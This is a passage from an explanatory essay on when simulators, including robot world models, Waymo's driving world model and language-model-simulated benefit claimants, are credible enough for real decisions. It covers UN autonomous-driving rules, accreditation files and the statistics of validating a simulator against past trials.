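| *Interactive World Simulator* | 4 tasks, 20 starting positions each | Strong | Slightly too high |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 tasks, 5 trials per task and controller | Better than an earlier model's | Too high |
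| *Mem-World* | 5 tasks | 0.97 | Too low, by a similar amount on each task |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of controller and task | 0.95 | Too high where real success is low |

Engineers can't infer much about one world model from another's high correlation. *ProWorld* reached a correlation of 0.95 on 12 pairs, but two other world models reached 0.67 and 0.33 on the same pairs. Engineers also can't apply a standard correction, because some world models make tasks too easy and others make them too hard.

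World models probably overstate success partly because the robot recordings they train on mostly show robots succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models tended to show a robot completing a task after a grasp that should have failed, although it compared them with a physics simulator, not a real robot. *ProWorld* added recordings of failures to the training data. For a controller that succeeds 10% of the time, the fitted prediction fell from 26% to 19%, still nearly double the true rate.

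The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports it for six controllers, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. The world model received the first image and the controller's whole sequence of actions, so the controller never had to react to a generated image. The actions may also reveal the result. For example, if a robot reaches for the same object twice, its first grasp probably failed.

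Physics simulators make large errors too. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every controller succeeded more often in simulation than on a real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated tests but only three of nine real ones. Such failures happened mainly because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and so easier to push out of place. Engineers can correct the bin's weight in a physics simulator, but a world model has no such number, so they would have to collect more video and retrain it.

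### The right ranking with the wrong failure rates

*SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between controllers carry over to the real robot even though the success rates don't. The relationship that *ProWorld* found shows how this can happen. With all rates in per cent, its fitted line is:

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

The table applies this line to the failure rates of four imaginary controllers.

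| Controller | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| B | 1% | 8.3% |
| C | 20% | 23.9% |
| D | 80% | 73.1% |

The simulator ranks all four correctly, with a correlation of 1. But it makes D look somewhat better than it is, and A fails 76 times as often in simulation as in reality.

This simulator is good enough for choosing between C and D. It is much less useful for choosing between A and B, even though A is ten times as reliable, because most of their simulated failures come from the simulator's own errors. Reliably distinguishing their simulated failure rates, 7.6% and 8.3%, would take about 21,000 simulated runs of each controller, while about 1,000 real runs of each would be enough to tell them apart. Even then, the simulator's errors would have to affect both controllers equally, since an error that affected A slightly more than B would reverse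 the ranking.

*ProWorld* makes no claims about controllers as reliable as A, but a car has to be far more reliable than a robot that sorts grapes. Engineers could use real trials to work out the line for their own simulator and correct its predictions. For very rare failures, this would take so many real trials that they would hardly need the simulator.

### What Waymo uses its world model for

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo (2026) says the model generates both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. It describes several uses:

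- simulating events too rare or dangerous to record in quantity, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a driver going the wrong way
- replaying a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding
- changing the weather, the time of day, the road layout or what other road users do
- turning ordinary dashcam videos into simulations with lidar

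Waymo expects this to help it expand to more places, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also reports. Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones, so readers can judge only whether the simulations look believable.

Waymo could make that comparison for ordinary driving. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by the time of the announcement, so it could start simulations from recorded scenes and compare what its software does in each simulation with what it did on the road. It can't do this for the elephant. Waymo says Genie 3's training on a huge, varied set of videos lets it simulate situations Waymo's cars never met. Those videos show what elephants look like, but the model has to extrapolate the lidar signal.

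Replaying a recorded drive with a different decision also requires predicting how people would react, because the recording doesn't show whether the other driver would have braked if the car had gone ahead.

Waymo says that with older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recorded images, the picture visibly breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Its world model keeps producing realistic images there. This is an advantage if the images are accurate, but with the older methods, engineers could see when they had run out of data.

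The world model is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the simulated car hits the elephant, engineers can investigate why and try to reproduce the fault on a test track, but they learn much less if the car stops safely.

### The UN rules on simulation tools

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, in two versions under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a treaty that includes the United States. That treaty's members are expected to start bringing the regulation into national law, but can decline if they explain why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

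Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

The manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that it must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must understand its simulation tools well enough for others to rely on the results and know their limitations. This evidence goes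 into a safety case, the kind of document Matlin wants for wargames.

An earlier UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), has an annex on assessing the credibility of simulation tools. The annex covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what skills their users need, and whether they suit the assessment.

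A national approval authority, or a technical service it designates, checks the evidence. Sidley says that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the new rules set few fixed pass marks and rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release. As with NASA's grades, the manufacturer and the assessor still have to decide how accurate a simulator needs to be.

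An assessor can also run confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these to be run in simulation, within the tools' scope and capability. If the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, the tests would share its errors. A proposal from the engineering association SAE, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors pick scenarios the manufacturer hadn't tested and ask for evidence on them. This would be especially useful for a world model, which may work well on the scenes its developers tried and badly on others.

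The credibility criteria apply to virtual testing tools in general, so a manufacturer that submitted results from a world model would presumably have to show that the model was credible, though it is much less clear how. A conventional simulator's scope might be certain road types, speeds and weather, but a world model will generate almost any scene that someone describes. The authority would need to know which scenes the manufacturer had compared with real recordings. A company that used the model only to find faults, and then reproduced them on a track, could probably rely on the track tests as evidence.

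Regulators have started to discuss a similar problem with the AI that drives the car. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Japanese paper from October 2026 on systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. The paper raises concerns that people can't see how such a system reaches its decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. These concerns would also apply to a world model, but the working papers from that autumn that GlobalAutoRegs summarises don't discuss generated test environments.

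Regulators are also considering whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a workshop on this had not yet settled the levels of credibility, the safety margins, or what qualifications the authorities' assessors would need. A new UN working group will review the rules on automated driving, including those on credibility and testing. Its first meeting starts on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

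## What evidence would justify using a simulator for a real decision?

Manufacturers of driverless cars will soon have international rules on when a simulation counts as evidence. Public agencies that simulate citizens usually have no such rules, but they can still collect the evidence for a simulator in an accreditation file, so that whoever approves the simulator can review it. An invented case shows what the file might contain.

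Each spring, 200,000 households must return a form to keep their housing benefit, and a benefits agency sends them a reminder. The agency has drafted two versions. Letter A explains what happens to people who miss the deadline, and letter B says that most households have already replied. All the reminders go out in the same week, so there is no time to try both letters on a few households first. The agency wants to show both letters to simulated claimants, played by a language model, and send the one that gets more replies.

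| Entry | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choose letter A or B for this spring's reminder, by comparing the share of simulated claimants who return the form within 30 days |
| Version | The model and its release date, the prompts, the claimants' profiles and all settings |
| Influence on the decision | High: staff find both letters acceptable, so the simulator decides |
| Consequence of error | Medium: about 2,200 more households miss the deadline and lose money until they reapply |
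| Acceptance criteria | Picks the better letter in at least 18 of 20 unseen past trials, and in more of them than staff or a simple rule |
| Referent | 20 unpublished trials of the agency's own letters, with replies counted from its records |
| Robustness runs | Same choice in at least 22 of 24 versions of the prompt; fewer predicted replies to letter B if it says that few households have replied |
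| Validated range | One-page letters in English, asking current claimants to return a form |
| Warning label | "Not tested on texts, emails, new claimants or other languages. Do not quote the predicted reply rates." |
| Accrediting person | The director of housing benefit |
| End of approval | After this mailing, or earlier if the supplier updates the model, staff edit the prompts or the form moves online |

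Most of these entries follow DoD's minimum list, and the ratings of influence and consequence come from the medical-device rules on model risk. The agency could fill in most of the file in an afternoon, but the acceptance criteria and the referent are much harder.

To estimate the consequence of an error, the agency needs to know how much a letter's wording usually affects take-up. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analysed 126 trials with 23 million people, including all the trials run by two of the largest US "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as a new sentence in a letter. The average change raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points. Suppose one of the agency's letters raises take-up by that much more than the other.

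The agency plans to send the simulator's choice to 180,000 households and the other letter to 20,000 picked at random. If the choice is wrong, 160,000 more households get the worse letter than if it is right, so 160,000 × 0.014 = 2,240 more households miss the deadline. Replies from the random 20,000 will let the agency check which letter was better, too late for this mailing but in time for the next one, and will give it another trial to test the simulator on.

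### Why 18 out of 20 isn't 90%

The agency's first draft of the criteria asked for a simulator that is right at least 90% of the time. A score of 18 out of 20 seems to meet that, but a worse simulator could get the same score by luck. To find out how much worse, the agency looks for the true accuracy p at which a score of 18 or more would happen only 5% of the time:

190 × p^18 × (1 − p)^2 + 20 × p^19 × (1 − p) + p^20 = 0.05

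The solution is p ≈ 0.72, so 18 correct results out of 20 show, with 95% confidence, only that the simulator is right at least 72% of the time.

Even a perfect score supports a claim of 90% accuracy only if there are enough trials. A simulator with exactly 90% accuracy would get 28 out of 28 with probability 0.9^28 = 0.052, and 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9^29 = 0.047. The agency would therefore need 29 correct out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it allowed one mistake. This test is also hard for good simulators to pass, since one with 95% accuracy would get 29 out of 29 less than a quarter of the time.

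The past trials can be wrong too. Suppose each trial sent each letter to 5,000 people, about 60% replied, and the letters really differed by 1.4 points. The typical sampling error in the difference is:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000) ≈ 0.98 percentage points

The better letter would then win only about 92% of the trials, and a perfect simulator would have about a 10% chance of agreeing with all 29. With 20,000 people per letter, that chance would rise to 94%. Batistoni and colleagues found that chance variation alone in the real results of the Ghana vaccination trial could produce a typical error of up to 14.3 percentage points.

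The agency has too few trials to show that the simulator is right 90% of the time, so it compares the simulator with the alternative of letting its communications staff choose. If they do little better than a coin toss, a simulator that is right 70% of the time is worth having. Before running any tests, the agency therefore sets the pass mark at 18 out of 20, because a score of 17 would support only 66%. It also asks staff who haven't seen the results to choose between the same letters.

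The comparison also includes a third method, a simple rule such as always picking the shorter letter. If the shorter letter did better in 18 of the 20 trials, the agency could use that rule instead of a simulator. In the Swedish vaccination trial, a standard statistical model that used four survey questions about vaccines predicted who would get vaccinated about as well as language models trained on the same pilot data.

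### Are the past trials like the next one?

The 72% applies to this spring's letters only if they resemble a random draw from the same pool as the 20 trials. For that, several things have to be true:

- **The 20 trials include the dull ones.** DellaVigna and Linos found an average effect of 8.7 points in academic journals, six times the nudge units' 1.4. In The Decision Lab's *Nudges Work (and practitioners know exactly how well)*, Linos attributes part of the gap to the "file drawer", where studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Differences in the kinds of nudge also explain much of it. For example, in-person contact works better than a letter but is harder to provide on a large scale.
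- **The trials tested different ideas.** If 15 of them compared a letter that stated a deadline with one that didn't, a simulator could get all 15 right by favouring deadlines. That would be little evidence about a choice between two letters that both state one.
- **The choices were about as hard.** It is easier to tell a good letter from a confusing one than to choose between two good ones. If the agency keeps only the trials with a clear winner, it removes some of the noise but also makes the test easier than the real choice.
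- **The trials counted replies.** Asking people whether they would reply is not enough. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* found that belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with climate action among real people. Among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.39. A simulator with the same fault might assume that claimants who approve of a letter will act on it.
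- **Nobody has used the results to improve the simulator.** To prevent staff from adjusting the prompts to fit, a statistician from another department could hold the results and score the predictions.

The robustness runs don't need any past trials. The agency tries every combination of four layouts for the claimants' profiles, three wordings of the question and both orders of the letters, which makes 24 versions. None of these changes should affect the choice.

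Another check is to change something that should affect the predictions. The climate study weakened or reversed the arguments in its messages. The simulated people's opinions generally moved in the expected direction, but their actions showed no consistent pattern. The agency can do the same by rewriting letter B to say that few households have replied. If the predicted replies stay the same, the simulator is probably not using the sentence the agency wants to test.

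The approval has to end when the model changes, because two models can give very different answers to the same question. Batistoni and colleagues trained four models on the same set of other vaccination studies, then used them to predict the effect of a cash payment in Sweden. The predictions were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, and the real effect was 4.7. After an update, the agency would have to run the 20 trials again and check that the new model hasn't learned their results.

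### The same simulator for other jobs

Suppose the agency only wants the simulated claimants to suggest objections to letter B. One might object that a household with no working printer can't return the form. Staff can check whether this is true without knowing how accurate the simulator is. The file then needs little more than the intended use, the simulator's version and a warning that a lack of objections doesn't mean the letter is fine. Hullman and colleagues call this kind of use "simulate-then-validate", because people test the simulation's suggestions before relying on them.

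Shortlisting letters for a field trial requires somewhat more evidence. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest using simulations to identify treatments worth testing on people, because their simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could get the size wrong. If the agency simulates ten letters and tests the best three, the field trial will show whether any of those three is bad. It won't show whether the simulator rejected a good letter, so the agency should also test one of the other seven, chosen at random.

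Suppose that next year the agency has time for a field trial but wants to save the effort. It also wants to know how many more replies the better letter will bring, so it can decide whether to pay for redesigning all its letters. This use needs everything in the file and a new criterion for the size of the effect. If the redesign is worth paying for only when replies rise by at least 1 point, an error of half a point could reverse the decision.

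In Batistoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, and the effect among the people set aside for the test was 4.7. But the published estimate was also 4.2, so it may have been in the model's training data. Other simulations have been much less accurate. In Park and colleagues' simulation, for example, the typical effect was about five times too large.

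A simulator that passed the test could still be worse than a trial. Suppose the agency sends each letter to 10,000 households, waits for the replies, and then sends the winner to the remaining 180,000. With a true difference of 1.4 points, the trial picks the better letter about 98% of the time. The expected gain, compared with sending everyone the worse letter, is:

10,000 × 0.014 + 180,000 × 0.014 × 0.98 ≈ 2,600 more replies

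If the agency uses the simulator to choose, it gains 200,000 × 0.014 = 2,800 replies when the simulator is right and none when it is wrong, so at 90% accuracy the expected gain is 2,520 replies. The simulator would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the trial, which also measures the size of the effect. Since the agency is sending the letters anyway, running the trial adds little more than a month's wait.

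When a trial is expensive, improving its design may save more than using a simulator. In Ghana, people in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, so measuring many people in a few villages was wasteful. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that spreading the same number of people over 134 villages instead of 45 would be as good as measuring 2.7 times as many people. Adding the simulated answers produced no detectable gain.

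### A real file with no referent

Few published simulations come with anything like this file, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides a large part of one. It simulates the market for AI models over 40 months. Language models play six AI companies, a regulator and four kinds of investor, while fixed rules govern the customers and the news media. The paper examines what happens if the organisations that test AI models keep their test questions secret. Secrecy should stop companies from training for the test, so scores should become a better guide to how satisfied customers are.

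In the simulation, secrecy reduced the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. One of those three, a clinical reasoning test, mostly measures knowledge, but its secret version gives more credit for reasoning. The simulated companies are better at reasoning, so their scores rise while customers are no more satisfied.

The paper supplies these parts of a file:

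- **Intended use.** The simulation is for generating hypotheses, and the paper says that it "predicts no real market".
- **Accuracy criterion.** The simulation should get the direction and order of the effects right, but not their size.
- **Sources of the data.** Dave and colleagues label each main assumption as calibrated to data, anchored to evidence or simply stipulated.
- **Verification.** The code keeps hidden information, such as the companies' true abilities, out of every prompt. If a model gives an unusable answer three times, a fixed fallback takes over and the program reports it.
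- **Robustness runs.** Replacing the language models with simple rules gave the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. Two other language models supported the main pattern, with three runs each per condition.
- **Limitations.** For example, the researchers assigned the customers' needs themselves and did not check them against what real users prefer.

In a control experiment, the tests were secret but measured the same mix of skills as the public ones. The gap on each test widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce, so the pattern comes from the change in the mix of skills, not from secrecy. The result is easy to check because recalculating the final scores under the public and secret mixes reproduces the direction on all 13 tests.

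The accuracy criterion can't be applied here because nobody can observe the real market with every test made secret. In the paper's table of evidence, the cells for comparison with an observable system contain "None". The checks establish that the result follows from the simulation's assumptions, some of which the researchers wrote by hand. Adding a test of expert knowledge at the start of the simulation stopped the gap from widening on clinical reasoning in every run that used simple rules.

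There is also no validated range, accrediting person or expiry date for an approval. These aren't necessary when a simulation is used only to generate hypotheses, but a regulator that wanted to cite the result as a reason to ban secret tests would need them, and would first need evidence from real tests.

### Who approves, and who has a say?

In the benefits case, the director signs because she is responsible for the mailing. She also commissioned the simulator and may want it to pass, so someone else should judge its accuracy.

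Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, want more than this. In a paper for a workshop in April 2026, they propose three preconditions for simulating whole societies with language models:

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.
2. Do not simulate people without their participation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability.

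The first matters to the agency because many of its claimants are poor or disabled. Luo and colleagues argue that past data on such groups reflect past discrimination, so a simulator can match the data and still misrepresent them. Suppose the agency used to cut off disabled claimants who couldn't fill in the form. They would be missing from its records of current claimants, and a simulator tested on those records might give a high score to a letter that doesn't help them. Where an agency can't validate a simulator for a group, Luo and colleagues want it to exclude that group and say so prominently.

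In their view, claimants have to take part in design, validation and interpretation, not just comment on the finished results. For example, claimants might tell the agency at the design stage that letter A frightens some people into giving up their claim. The agency would then count abandoned claims as well as returned forms.

A simulator can be accurate even when its output differs from a community's own account, so Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any such difference as a failure of the model. For example, claimants may say that letter B would annoy them but reply to it more often in a trial. A simulator that predicted the extra replies would be right about them, and the annoyance would be a separate reason not to send the letter.

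For accountability, they want a public record of who made each important choice, validation that the commissioner doesn't control, and a way for affected people to challenge the result. They also want developers to publish a report on how they built and tested the simulator, and to update it as people use the simulator for new problems. An agency under pressure to cut spending could use the same simulated claimants to find the letter that gets the fewest replies. A public record of the simulator's intended use would make this harder to do quietly.

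These requirements suit the simulations Luo and colleagues have in mind, such as one that predicts how immigrants would respond to new enforcement measures. For one reminder letter, spending an afternoon with a dozen claimants and publishing a copy of the file would probably be enough.

### Is unaided judgement any better?

Few agencies have 20 trials of similar letters. If they need those trials before they can use a simulator, most will let their staff choose the letter instead, and staff don't have to prove that they are right 70% of the time.

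The evidence suggests that unaided judgement is a fairly poor guide to which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested people who write political messages for a living. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), these professionals were no better than laypeople at predicting which of 172 messages on 21 issues would persuade. Hewitt et al. (2024) studied 617 political advertisements that campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people and found that common theories of persuasion were of limited help in predicting which ones would work.

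Human judgement still has some value. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. Their predictions correlated with the real effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects, as simulated people also tend to do.

The objection has some merit. If staff are right only half the time, using a simulator that is right 72% of the time would prevent about 490 missed deadlines in an average spring (0.22 × 2,240), and insisting on 90% accuracy would lose that benefit.

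But the agency knows the 72% figure only because it tested the simulator. An untested simulator might be no better than the staff, or worse, and its mistakes may be harder to challenge. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulated result enters the official record, people may treat it as an established fact in later work.

Twenty trials may be too few to show that the simulator is better than staff. Suppose staff pick the winner in 14 of them, and the simulator picks it in the same 14 and four more. The two disagree on only four trials, and if they were equally good, the simulator would be right on all four by chance one time in 16.

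Instead of simulating claimants, the agency could rely on judgement or ask a language model to forecast the effect directly. Vivalt tested such forecasts on 3,068 effects from 39 economics papers, a far longer track record than any agency is likely to have for its simulated claimants.

An agency with no past trials could reasonably let a simulator choose between two letters that staff already consider acceptable, as long as it sends the other letter to a random group and counts the replies to each. A mistake would do no more harm than a bad guess by staff, and each mailing would add a trial to the record. At one mailing a year, collecting 20 trials would take 20 years, so agencies that send similar letters should share their trials.

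This argument doesn't apply to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as abolishing the reminder or cutting a benefit because simulated claimants coped without it. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, make the best case for doing without forecasts. They consider predicting a policy's specific effects in an emergency implausible. The university emergency planners described earlier, who worked with the researchers on a simulation of 13,000 people, could instead check in person each problem the simulation raised.
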